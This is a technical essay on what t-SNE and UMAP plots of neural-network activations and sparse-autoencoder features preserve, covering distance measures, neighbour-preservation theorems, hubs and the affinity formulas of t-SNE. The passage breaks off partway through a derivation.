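# What t-SNE and UMAP plots preserve, and how to read them when they show a model's learned representations

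## Two-dimensional plots of model activations

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding) and UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) are algorithms for drawing high-dimensional data on a flat page. Each takes a collection of vectors, often hundreds or thousands of numbers long, and gives every vector a position in two dimensions, so that vectors with similar numbers tend to land near one another. Geneticists use the two algorithms to look at populations, and cell biologists use them to look at tissues. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, use them to look at what a network has learned, and they sometimes offer the resulting picture as evidence. How good that evidence is depends on which facts about the vectors survive the trip to two dimensions.

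### A layer's activations as a cloud of points

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer consists of units, or artificial neurons, and each unit outputs one number for a given input. The vector of these numbers is the layer's activation for that input. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues pointed out in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2016) that this vector depends only on the network's learned parameters and the previous layer's activation, so one can treat it as an alternative representation of the input that the network has learned.

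One of their networks had four hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 1,000 units each. Recording one hidden layer's response to 2,000 images gives 2,000 points in a space with 1,000 axes, called the full space here. Other architectures give more than one point per input. A convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time, applies the same units to every patch of an image and so produces one vector per patch. A language model produces one vector per token (a word or a piece of a word) at every layer.

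Whether two of these points are close depends on the distance used. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Cosine distance compares only the vectors' directions and ignores their lengths. It equals 1 − (x · y)/(‖x‖‖y‖), which is one minus the cosine of the angle between x and y, so it ranges from 0 for vectors that point the same way, through 1 for vectors at right angles, to 2 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

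The choice between Euclidean and cosine distance can change which points count as close. Take x = (1, 2), y = (2, 4) and z = (2, 1). The Euclidean distance from x is about 2.24 to y and 1.41 to z, so z is closer. But y points in the same direction as x, so its cosine distance from x is 0, compared with 0.2 for z, and y is closer by that measure. If all vectors have length 1, both measures rank neighbours in the same order, because the squared Euclidean distance is then exactly twice the cosine distance.

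A point's k nearest neighbours are the k other points closest to it under a distance measure the analyst chooses. The analyst also chooses k, which is usually small compared with the size of the dataset.

Activations are plotted in two dimensions because people are very good at seeing which dots on a page sit together, whereas nobody can read a table of the 1,999,000 pairwise distances between two thousand points. In their review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) class such plots as exploratory data analysis, the practice of looking at data before having a hypothesis to test. They cite the statistician John Tukey, who called the picture-examining eye "the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated". Their examples include a cluster of retracted papers that turned up in a plot of biomedical abstracts, and duplicated samples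 and wrong labels that plots had exposed. They also warn that a flat picture inevitably loses some of the information in the full space, and that a visual impression can be misleading and still hard to dismiss.

### From PCA to UMAP

Principal component analysis (PCA), from the early 20th century, is the oldest way to flatten a cloud of points. It is the linear projection that keeps the most variance. PCA finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. A PCA plot uses the first two directions as its axes. The earliest PCA plot that de Bodt and colleagues could find is from 1960 and shows the shells of 48 turtles.

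PCA is useful because it measures how much of the data's variance a plot leaves out. In the review's examples, the first two principal components captured 49.1% of the variance for a set of mouse brain cells (after preprocessing), but only 6.6% for 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia that a language model had converted into 768-dimensional vectors. The Wikipedia vectors are more like the activations that interpretability researchers plot.

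Multidimensional scaling (MDS), which dates from the 1950s and 1960s, places points on the page so that the distance between every pair, near or far, matches their distance in the full space as closely as possible. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, it produced a fuzzy picture with no useful structure. De Bodt and colleagues say MDS failed because the distances between pairs tend to be similar in high-dimensional data. A plane can't reproduce this pattern for many points, since at most three points in a plane can all be the same distance from one another.

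Neighbour-embedding methods are designed to preserve only the nearest neighbours, not most of the distances. Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Roweis published the first of them, stochastic neighbor embedding (SNE), in 2002. In 2008, Laurens van der Maaten and Hinton published t-SNE, a modification that reduces crowding by allowing some neighbours to be further apart on the page. Leland McInnes, John Healy and James Melville published UMAP in 2018. It developed from an accelerated version of t-SNE and pulls neighbours together more strongly, so its clusters are more compact. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, both methods produced many separate clusters on recognisable topics such as video games or mathematics, which PCA and MDS had not done. That success is a large part of why the two became standard.

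### How the plots entered interpretability

By the mid-2010s, machine-learning papers already included plots of hidden layers. In a well-known example from 2015, DeepMind used t-SNE to plot how the last hidden layer of DQN, a network it had trained to play Atari games, represented game states. Each point in the plot is one game state.

Rauber and colleagues complained a year later that authors mostly used such plots as illustrations, and set out to learn something from them. They ran t-SNE on hidden layers for 2,000 test images at a time and scored each plot by the share of every point's six nearest neighbours in the plot that belonged to the same class. The score was 89.12% for the raw pixels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and still 83.78% for the last hidden layer of an untrained network with random parameters. Training then made the separation between digits far cleaner.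 But a plot of a hidden layer can show tidy clusters of digits even when the network has learned nothing, because the clusters were already present in the images.

Shan Carter and colleagues worked on a larger scale in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019). They passed one million images through InceptionV1, an image classifier, recorded the activation at one random patch of each image, and laid out the resulting vectors with UMAP. Since a million dots are hard to interpret, they divided the plot into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated a synthetic image of the kind that would produce each average. The result resembles a map with animal heads in one region, lettering in another, and a stretch where water turns into beach and then into rocky cliffs.

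A cell's averaged picture is a fair summary only if the activations in that cell are also similar in the full space. The atlas paper states that the routes from water to cliffs are smooth on the page, but that nobody knows how they run through the full space.

Later plots often show something other than inputs. The units of a network make poor objects of study, because one unit can respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their remedy was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, simpler network which they trained to rewrite each activation x of the first as a sum of learned directions:

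x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F

Here b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a direction in the full space, and the nonnegative number fᵢ(x) measures how strongly that direction is present in x. There are usually more directions than the layer has units. Training penalizes the autoencoder for both the error in the sum and the total size of the fᵢ. The second penalty pushes most of the fᵢ to zero, so a few directions account for any one activation. The learned directions, together with their strengths, are called features, and many of them respond to something a person can name.

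An SAE yields thousands or millions of features, and researchers have returned to UMAP to survey them. Bricken and colleagues published an interactive plot of 4,096 features from one autoencoder together with 512 from a smaller one. They also ran UMAP on the feature directions from three autoencoders of different sizes, up to 16,384 features, and saw many clusters, including ones for Arabic script and for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text). They took this as confirmation that similar features have small angles between their vectors. This infers a property of the full space from a two-dimensional plot, but the inference is fairly modest, since directions at small angles are near neighbours and UMAP is designed to preserve neighbours. Still, the angles can be computed directly, and the plot doesn't replace that calculation.

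The following year, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together the features explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. A plot of the features therefore leaves out whatever the autoencoder missed, in addition to any information UMAP loses. The team again released an interactive UMAP plot, but they measured closeness by the cosine similarity (one minus the cosine distance) between feature vectors in the full space. Near a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge they found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, then Lake Tahoe and Yosemite farther away, and tourist attractions in other parts of the world farther still.

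*Scaling Monosemanticity* also comments on how far apart groups of features lie in its two-dimensional figures. Around an immunology feature, it describes a cluster about legal and social immunity as "quite separated from the rest". Around a feature for inner conflict, it describes features about balancing trade-offs as near features about opposing principles and relatively far from features about guilt and emotional struggle. These descriptions may well be right, but the distance between two groups on a page is a different kind of fact from which features are next to each other.

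These plots have since become routine, and some of the people who use them have become more careful. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) call UMAP a common choice for displaying SAE features and warn that it can place similar features far apart and unrelated ones close together. Their tool, which they demonstrate on Google's language model Gemma 2 2B, shows the UMAP view next to a graph computed from distances in the full space. In one of their examples, two features about music albums are nearest neighbours in the full space, but the UMAP view distorts how close they are.

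Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied classifiers that detect suicidal thoughts in online posts, and asked whether risk factors such as financial crisis have a clear place in the classifiers' activations. They plotted SAE directions, scaled to length 1, with UMAP and gave the plot a "primarily exploratory and qualitative role". For measurement, they used a number that does not depend on the plot, the cosine distance between the average representation of posts about a topic and that of unrelated posts.

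### What readers ask of a plot

Whether the dots are digits, image patches or SAE features, people put much the same questions to the picture:

1. Which points are alike?
2. Which points form groups?
3. How far apart are the groups?
4. How tight is each group?
5. Which points are outliers?

A list of each point's nearest neighbours in the full space is enough to tell which points are alike and which form groups, even without any distances. The list would show which features are closest to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and a group would be a set of points that mostly appear in one another's lists. t-SNE and UMAP were designed to show likeness and grouping, but a given plot may show them incorrectly.

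The distance between groups and the tightness of a group depend on the actual sizes of distances, which the list of neighbours does not include. A reader who notes that the legal-immunity features lie far from the medical ones, or that one cluster is dense and another loose, is looking for information that the algorithm was not designed to keep.

The word "outlier" has two meanings here. Rauber and colleagues used "visual outliers" for points whose neighbours belong to another class. In their digit plot, several of these were images the network had misclassified, such as a 3 classified as a 5. They noted that reading outliers this way assumes the plot has preserved the structure of the full space. An outlier in this sense is defined by neighbours and labels, so one can check it against the list of neighbours.

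People more often use "outlier" to mean a point that lies far from everything else. Even the most isolated point in the full space has k nearest neighbours, and a method designed to keep neighbours together may place the point beside them. De Bodt and colleagues describe something similar in plots of human genomes, where a child of parents from different continents may appear inside one ancestry cluster rather than between two. A plot without isolated points is therefore only weak evidence that the data contain no outliers, though an isolated point that does appear may be worth checking.

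## Keeping neighbours and keeping distances are different goals

MDS is designed to preserve the distances between points, while t-SNE and UMAP are designed only to keep each point near its neighbours. A plot can show the right neighbours without having even roughly the right distances. Preserving neighbours is a weaker requirement than preserving distances, but it still can't always be met in two dimensions.

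### Two definitions

Metric preservation means that distances in the plot are proportional to distances in the full space, within a stated error. Write f(x) for the position that a point x gets in the plot. The plot preserves the metric up to an error ε if there is one scale λ such that, for every pair of points x and y,

λ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ (1 + ε)λ‖x − y‖

With ε = 0, the plot is an exact scale drawing. The scale has to be the same everywhere, so a centimetre represents the same distance on the left of the page as on the right.

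A plot preserves neighbours if points that are neighbours in the full space are also neighbours in the plot, and vice versa. This depends only on how each point's distances to the others are ranked. For example, if a method draws four points on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11 as 0, 1, 100 and 101, every point keeps its ranking of the other three, including its nearest neighbour. But the gap between the two pairs grows from 9 to 99, so a reader who measures it on the plot will be wrong by a factor of 11.

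A scale drawing keeps neighbours, but a drawing with a 10% error in its distances may not. If a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1.00 and 1.05, an error that large can swap their order.

Few plots keep all neighbours, so people usually measure the share a plot keeps. For each point, they count how many of its k nearest neighbours in the full space are also among its k nearest in the plot. This count ignores order, and Han, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Differential rank preservation manifold learning*, point out that a plot can recover exactly the right neighbours and still put the nearest one in fifth place. So even in a plot with a perfect score, the dot closest to the Golden Gate Bridge feature may not represent the feature most like it.

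### Equal distances on a flat page

The simplest case in which a flat plot can't preserve distances is a set of many points that are all equally far apart. In a space with 1,000 axes, you can construct such a set by putting one point on each axis at distance 1 from the origin, which makes every pair √2 apart. In a plane, at most three points can all be the same distance from each other.

Among any four points in the plane, the largest distance is at least √2 ≈ 1.41 times the smallest, and a square attains this ratio. The bound holds because some three of the points form an angle of at least 90°, and the side opposite that angle is at least √2 times as long as the shorter of the other two sides. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists the smallest possible ratios for larger sets: about 1.62 for five points, 1.90 for six and exactly 2 for seven.

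When n equidistant points are drawn in the plane, the smallest possible ratio of the largest distance to the smallest grows like √n for large n. If we scale a drawing so that the closest two points are 1 apart, the drawing's ratio equals its largest distance, D. Discs of radius ½ around the points don't overlap, and all of them fit inside a disc of radius D + ½ around any one point. Comparing areas gives n/4 ≤ (D + ½)², so D is at least (√n − 1)/2. A square grid has a ratio of √2(√n − 1), so the smallest possible ratio grows no faster than √n. For 10,000 equidistant points, every drawing has some pair at least 49 times as far apart as some other pair.

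Such a drawing would show some pairs of points close together and others far apart, and some points in the middle and others at the rim, but none of these differences exist in the data.

### How many dimensions distances need

If two dimensions are too few, how many are enough? The classic answer is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma from 1984. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, state it as follows. For any n points and any ε between 0 and ½, there is a map f into m dimensions, with m at most a constant times (log n)/ε², such that for every pair

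(1 − ε)‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x − y‖²

The formula for m does not include the original number of dimensions. The map can be as simple as rotating the cloud at random, keeping the first m coordinates and rescaling. For a single pair, the chance of an error larger than ε shrinks exponentially as m grows. There are only about n²/2 pairs, so an m of order log n is likely to keep the error within ε for all of them.

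This result is useful for compressing data but not for plotting it, since a plot has only two or three dimensions. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, quote a version with explicit constants, in which 12 ln(n)/ε² dimensions are enough to keep the squared distances between n points within a fraction ε of their original values. For 10,000 points, that is 443 dimensions if squared distances may be off by 50%, and 11,053 if they may be off by 10%.

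Larsen and Nelson proved that, for nearly all values of ε, there are sets of n points for which every map with the guarantee above needs at least a constant times (log n)/ε² dimensions. Earlier work had ruled out using far fewer dimensions only for linear maps. Their result also covers nonlinear maps, which include t-SNE and UMAP.

The proof is a counting argument. It takes the unit vectors along the axes and adds many more vectors, each a scaled sum of a chosen subset of the axis vectors. The distances from a sum to the axis vectors determine which subset went into it. If a map keeps distances within ε, one can still recover every subset from the drawing. But there are a huge number of ways to choose the subsets, and a low-dimensional drawing has too few distinguishable arrangements to match them all.

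Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, has since determined the optimal dimension up to a constant factor for all n and all ε below ½, and a linear map attains it. So in the worst case, using a nonlinear map can reduce the required dimension by at most a constant factor.

These results describe the worst case. If points lie on a flat sheet inside a 1,000-dimensional space, a two-dimensional plot can preserve every distance between them. How well a plot can preserve distances in real data depends on whether the data are more like the sheet or the equidistant points.

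### Why high-dimensional distances look alike

There is a general reason to expect nearly equidistant points in high dimensions. If we draw two points at random from a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, where each coordinate is independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their squared distance is a sum of d independent terms, each with mean 2 and variance 8. The sum has mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d), so the distance is about √(2d), with a standard deviation of about 1 however large d is. As d grows, the typical distance grows but the spread stays about the same, so all distances become nearly equal in relative terms, an effect called the concentration of distances.

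Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, illustrate it with 10,000 such distances. In 300 dimensions, none was below 20 and most were around 25. The points in such a cloud are nearly equidistant, so most of the variation in distance in a flat plot of them must come from the projection.

Concentration also makes nearest neighbours unstable. Every point still has one, but it is hardly closer than the other points, and Nielsen and colleagues note that a small amount of noise is likely to change which point it is. A plot may then accurately preserve neighbour lists that were already unreliable in the original data.

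The calculation assumes the coordinates are independent, but the units of a neural network are far from independent. Nielsen and colleagues compared internal vectors of five language models using ordinary distance measures and were surprised not to find concentration in every case.

### Hubs

A plot that gives up on preserving distances may still be unable to preserve neighbours, because the plane limits how many points can share the same nearest neighbour.

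If x is the nearest neighbour of both y and z, then y and z are at least as far from each other as either is from x. The angle at x is therefore the largest in the triangle, so it is at least 60°. At most six such angles fit around a point in the plane, so no point there can be the nearest neighbour of more than six others. Six is possible only if the others form a regular hexagon centred on x, where each corner is exactly as close to two other corners as it is to x.

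Longer neighbour lists have a similar limit. If we divide the plane around x into seven equal wedges, each is a little over 51° wide. When two points share a wedge, the one farther from x is nearer to the other point than to x. So only the k points closest to x in each wedge can have x among their k nearest neighbours, and x can be on at most 7k lists.

A point can be the nearest neighbour of many more points in high dimensions than in two. For example, x could be at the origin of a space with 1,000 axes, with one point at distance 1 in both directions along each axis. These 2,000 points are at least √2 from each other, so x is the nearest neighbour of all of them.

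That example is contrived, but points that are near neighbours of many others also arise naturally. The k-occurrence of a point is the number of other points that have it among their k nearest neighbours. The average over all points is exactly k. A hub is a point whose k-occurrence is far above k, and *GICDM* (2026) defines an antihub as a point whose k-occurrence is zero.

Concentration can produce hubs. In the Gaussian cloud, the squared distance from x to a typical other point is about ‖x‖² + d. A point slightly closer to the centre than most is therefore slightly closer to typical other points, and when all distances are nearly equal, that small difference is enough to make it a near neighbour of many points. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) measures the effect by the skewness of the k-occurrences, which is 0 when they are spread symmetrically around their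 average. For Gaussian data, the skewness rose from −0.10 to 11.62 as the dimension increased. When every vector was scaled to length 1, it rose only to 0.37, as expected if hubs form because they are near the centre. Cosine distance has the same effect as this scaling because it ignores length.

Nielsen and colleagues set k = 10 and call a point a hub if it is on at least 100 lists. A point in the plane can be on at most 70 such lists, by the wedge argument, so every hub must drop off at least 30 lists in any two-dimensional plot. They generally found hubs when they compared the internal vectors of language models by ordinary distance measures.

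### How many dimensions neighbours need

Snoeck and colleagues asked how many dimensions are needed to keep a given pattern of neighbours. They describe the pattern as a graph with n points and a link between any two that count as neighbours. A drawing α-preserves the graph if, for some radius r, linked points are less than r apart and unlinked points are at least αr apart.

When α = 1, one can recover the graph from the drawing by linking all pairs closer than r. When α is below 1, linked and unlinked pairs may overlap between αr and r, so a smaller α is easier to satisfy. The definition is much more lenient than metric preservation, since unlinked points may end up at any distance beyond αr. Equidistant points, for example, can easily satisfy it. Any cut-off links either every pair or none, and in both cases one can place the points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on along a line.

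The hard cases are graphs in which many points share a neighbour without being neighbours of each other. The extreme case is a star, in which one central point is linked to all the others and there are no other links. For a star with n points, the drawing must fit n − 1 outer points within r of the centre while keeping them at least αr from one another. Comparing volumes shows that at most (1 + 2/α)^m outer points fit in m-dimensional Euclidean space. In the plane, that is at most 9 outer points for α = 1 and 25 for α = ½. A star with 10,000 points needs at least 9 dimensions for α = 1 and at least 6 for α = ½. The required dimension grows like log n because the number of separated points that fit in a ball grows exponentially with the dimension.

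Snoeck and colleagues extend the packing argument to other graphs. Points that share a ball of radius αr/2 are less than αr apart, so all of them must be linked to one another. If the graph doesn't split into a few fully linked groups, the drawing must occupy many such balls. If one can also get from any point to any other in a few links, all those balls must fit into a small region. A graph chosen at random from all graphs on n points almost always has both properties: any two points are at most two links apart, and no fully linked group has more than about 2√n members. It follows that for n ≥ 82, all but a fraction 2^(−n/5) of graphs need a dimension of at least

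(ln n − 2 ln 2) / (2 ln(8/α))

The paper uses the doubling dimension, the smallest d such that 2^d balls of half the radius can always cover a ball. The plane has doubling dimension 3. Some space of dimension log₂ n, rounded up, is always sufficient, so the dimension needed is of order log n for almost all graphs. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives the same growth in n for keeping distances, even though keeping neighbours is a far weaker requirement.

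Clusters lower the requirement only in some cases. Snoeck and colleagues took graphs in which n points fall into k clusters, with links more likely within a cluster than between clusters. If every pair within a cluster is linked and α is below 1, a drawing can collapse each cluster to a single point, and the requirement falls to order log k. If links within clusters are likely but not certain, the requirement is again of order log n. For α above 1, it is of order log n even when the clusters are fully linked. A drawing can still keep each cluster together while scrambling which points are next to each other inside it.

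### How far the theorems reach

The formula for general spaces gives a weak bound at the sizes people plot. With α = 1, it requires at least about 1.9 dimensions for 10,000 points, which allows a two-dimensional plot, and it rules out the plane only above roughly a million points. The result for Euclidean space with α = 1 is much stronger. Almost all graphs on n points need at least n/15 − ¼ dimensions, or 667 for 10,000 points.

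But almost all graphs are nothing like a list of nearest neighbours, because a typical graph on 10,000 points links each point to about 5,000 others at random. Snoeck and colleagues also study graphs in which every point has the same small number of links, which is closer to the real case. Most of these need on the order of log n/log log n dimensions, so the requirement still grows with the number of points. With ten links per point and 10,000 points, though, the explicit bound is only about 1.5, and the n/15 result does not apply. The theorems refute the idea that a constant number of dimensions is enough in general, but they don't show that a particular plot of 10,000 activations has lost its neighbours. A hub on more than 7k lists is better evidence of that, because it is a fact about the dataset itself.

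Real neighbour graphs also have a structure that random links lack. For example, if the points lie along a curve, their graph is roughly a chain, and a chain fits on a line however many points it has. The fit depends on the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data really vary. De Bodt and colleagues say that in many fields this seems to be much smaller than the number of coordinates. Hubs may depend on it too. According to *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021), Radovanović and colleagues attribute hubs to high intrinsic dimension. If so, data with two or three intrinsic dimensions could avoid most of the problems described here. Snoeck and colleagues leave data of this kind as an open problem.

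α-preservation is also all or nothing, since a single misplaced pair is enough to break it. A plot that keeps half of every neighbour list fails the definition completely, and may still be a good place to look for hypotheses. De Bodt and colleagues make a related point about clustering algorithms, which attract less criticism than plots although they arguably distort the data more, by reducing each point to the label of its group. I find that persuasive as a defence of looking at plots, though it does nothing for any particular pair of dots. Snoeck and colleagues also leave open what fraction of neighbourhoods a drawing in a fixed number of dimensions could keep at best, so for now one has to measure what a given plot has kept.

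## How t-SNE builds a plot

t-SNE converts distances in the full space and distances on the page into affinities, weights that express how strongly two points count as neighbours. It then moves the points around the page to make the two sets of affinities as similar as it can. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, give a formula for each step. Much of what a reader may later look for in the plot disappears in the first few formulas, before t-SNE has moved a single point.

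### Gaussian affinities

For each point xᵢ, t-SNE computes an affinity to every other point xⱼ:

p(i→j) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all points except xᵢ. The numerator is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on xᵢ, whose width is the bandwidth σᵢ. Dividing by the sum makes the affinities from xᵢ to the other points add up to 1, so one can read p(i→j) as the probability of picking xⱼ as a neighbour of xᵢ.

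Suppose a point has only three others around it, at squared distances 1, 2 and 4, and 2σ² = 1. The numerators are e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368, e⁻² ≈ 0.135 and e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018, which add up to 0.522. Dividing by that sum gives affinities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The farthest point is twice as far away as the nearest, but its affinity is about 20 times smaller.

A fourth point at distance 5 would have an affinity of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. At distance 50, its affinity would be more than a thousand orders of magnitude smaller, but both values are effectively zero. Moving the point from 5 to 50 changes almost nothing in the rest of the calculation, so in practice its true distance can't be recovered from the affinities.

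t-SNE therefore relies on short distances being meaningful. Van der Maaten and Hinton warn that this may fail for data with many intrinsic dimensions. As a partial remedy, they suggest running t-SNE on the representation that a neural network has learned instead of on the raw data.

### How perplexity sets the bandwidth

The analyst doesn't choose the bandwidths directly, but sets one number for the whole dataset, the perplexity. The perplexity of a point's affinities is 2 to the power H, where

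H = −Σⱼ p(i→j) log₂ p(i→j)

H is the Shannon entropy, which measures in bits how evenly the affinities are spread. If a point has equal affinity to m others and none to the rest, its perplexity is m. Van der Maaten and Hinton therefore describe perplexity as a smooth measure of the effective number of neighbours. In the example, H is about 1.03 bits and the perplexity is about 2.04, so the three points count as roughly two neighbours.

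A wider bandwidth makes the affinities more even, which raises the entropy. For each point, t-SNE runs a binary search for the σᵢ that gives the requested perplexity. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values, and most implementations now default to 30.

The search gives points in dense regions a narrow bandwidth and points in sparse regions a wide one. This lets t-SNE handle both kinds of region, but it also removes their difference in density from the affinities. If every distance in the example were ten times as long, the squared distances would be 100, 200 and 400. The search would then find 2σ² = 100, and the affinities would again be 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. For the same reason, a tight cluster and a cluster with the same arrangement but ten times the width have identical affinities inside them, provided other points are far enough away. The bandwidths reflect how spread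 out each point's surroundings are, but t-SNE doesn't use them after computing the affinities.

Perplexity also determines how many distances t-SNE uses. *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (Böhm, Berens and Kobak, 2020) explains that modern implementations compute affinities only between each point and its nearest neighbours, and set all others to exactly zero. The number of neighbours is three times the perplexity, so a perplexity of 30 gives each point 90. In MNIST, the set of 70,000 handwritten digits used in the paper, that means at most about 0.26% of pairs have a nonzero affinity.

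Even the distances inside the neighbourhood often matter little, so t-SNE can produce nearly the same plot from a list of neighbours alone. Böhm and colleagues gave the same affinity to every pair in which one point was among the other's 15 nearest neighbours, and zero to every other pair. The resulting plot of the digits was almost identical to the default one, and they report that this is typical.

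### Why adding a constant changes nothing

If we add 100 to each squared distance in the example, they become 101, 102 and 104. Every numerator is multiplied by e⁻¹⁰⁰, and so is the sum, so the affinities don't change. But the distances are now 10.05, 10.10 and 10.20, so the ratio of the farthest to the nearest has fallen from 2 to about 1.015.

The same thing happens for any constant C, because

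exp(−(δ² + C)/2σ²) = exp(−C/2σ²) · exp(−δ²/2σ²)

where δ is a distance in the full space. The first factor on the right is the same for every neighbour of a given point. It appears in the numerator and in every term of the sum, so it cancels. This property is shift invariance, and Lee and Verleysen (2011), in *Shift-invariant similarities circumvent distance concentration in stochastic neighbor embedding and variants*, derive it in this way.

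The perplexity search stops at the same σ before and after the shift, so the cancellation still holds. At any given σ, the original and shifted distances give the same affinities and therefore the same entropy. In the example, 2σ² = 1 gives a perplexity of 2.04 in both cases.

Multiplying all distances by a constant also leaves the affinities unchanged, here because the bandwidths scale by the same factor. Verma, in *Perils of Using t-SNE (and friends)*, combines the two operations on three points. If we read his numbers as squared distances, the three pairs of points start with squared distances of 5, 10 and 10. Adding 10,000 and then dividing by 10,000 gives 1.0005, 1.0010 and 1.0010. The points are now almost equidistant, but t-SNE gives them the same affinities as before.

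There is always a real set of points with shifted distances like these. We can construct one by giving each point its own extra axis and moving it √(C/2) along that axis. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between any two points then grows by C/2 + C/2 = C. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that n − 1 dimensions are always enough for n points, and uses the construction to prove theorems about what a plot can't reveal.

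Lee and Verleysen see shift invariance as the main reason for t-SNE's success. Distances concentrate in high dimensions, so few squared distances there are close to zero, whereas many are in a plane. Rescaling alone can't make the two distributions similar, but first subtracting a constant from the high-dimensional squared distances brings them much closer. Because its affinities are shift-invariant, t-SNE gets the benefit of this subtraction without the constant having to be specified.

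To test the idea, Lee and Verleysen changed the formula so that the sum also included each point's zero distance to itself. That distance stays at zero when the others shift, so the constant no longer cancels. The altered version preserved neighbours less well than ordinary t-SNE, both on 1,000 points from a 30-dimensional Gaussian and on 1,000 handwritten digits.

Near-duplicates weaken ordinary t-SNE in a similar way. In another test, Lee and Verleysen duplicated half of the digit images and added noise to both copies. Each image then had one neighbour much closer than all the others. A perplexity of 50 requires a bandwidth wide enough to include points at ordinary distances, and at that width those points all have nearly the same affinity. t-SNE still placed the copies together but preserved the rest of each neighbourhood poorly.

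When d is large, independent noise with variance s² in each of d coordinates adds nearly the same amount, about 2ds², to every squared distance. Shift invariance removes most of this effect, which is useful if the noise is of no interest. But it also removes information about how large the gap between two groups is compared with the spread inside them. Bergam and colleagues generated two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, all the distances became nearly equal, but the t-SNE plot looked much the same.

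Many analysts first reduce their data with PCA; van der Maaten and Hinton reduced theirs to 30 dimensions. The invariance is then no longer exact, because PCA may discard part of what the shift added. Even so, Bergam and colleagues got similar plots from datasets whose clusters differed greatly in separation.

### One affinity per pair

The affinity p(i→j) usually differs from p(j→i), because the two points have different bandwidths and different sums. t-SNE averages them to get a single affinity for the pair:

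pᵢⱼ = (p(i→j) + p(j→i)) / 2n

Here n is the number of points, and dividing by it makes the affinities add up to 1 over the whole dataset. Averaging discards the direction of the relationship. If the affinity between two points is 0.2 in each direction, the result is the same as if it were 0.4 in one direction and 0 in the other. The points are mutual neighbours in the first case, but in the second, one may lie at the edge of the data and the other in a dense region, where it has many closer neighbours.

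Van der Maaten and Hinton average in this way because of outliers. If all points shared one bandwidth, a very distant point would have almost no affinity with any other, and its position on the page would hardly affect the result. With the formula above, each point's affinities add up to at least 1/(2n), which is half the average total of 1/n. The fit therefore gets worse if t-SNE places an outlier far from all other points on the page, however remote it is in the full space.

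### Crowding and the heavy tail

t-SNE also needs affinities between positions on the page. If yᵢ is the position of xᵢ in the plot, then

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

with the sum over all pairs k ≠ l. The numerator has the shape of a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives t-SNE its "t".

This formula has no bandwidth for individual points, so the same scale applies across the whole plot. A point's neighbours in the full space are its closest few dozen points, however far away they are, while its neighbours in the plot are the points within a certain distance. Two clusters with the same affinities but very different densities therefore need similar spacing in the plot, and the formula doesn't restore the density information that the bandwidths removed.

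SNE, the predecessor of t-SNE, used a Gaussian on the page too. Van der Maaten and Hinton replaced the Gaussian because of what they call the crowding problem, which is that a plane has too little room for points at moderate distances. If points fill a ten-dimensional region evenly, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many within distance 2r of a given point as within distance r. If the plot draws the points within distance r in a disc of radius r, it needs a disc of radius 32r to fit all the points within distance 2r at the same density. Ten dimensions is realistic, since van der Maaten and Hinton estimate that the handwritten digits have about ten intrinsic dimensions.

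SNE uses a Gaussian to compute affinities in the plot, so a point that has to go this far out has a much smaller affinity there than in the full space. SNE therefore pulls it back. Each pull is tiny, but there are so many that they squeeze the points together in the middle and prevent gaps from opening between clusters.

The Student t-distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian. Two points can be far apart on the page and still have a moderate affinity. Lee and Verleysen (2010), in *On the Role and Impact of the Metaparameters in t-distributed Stochastic Neighbor Embedding*, work out how much this stretches distances. If we ignore differences between the normalising sums, a distance δ in the full space has the same affinity as a distance

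d = √(exp(δ²/2σ²) − 1)

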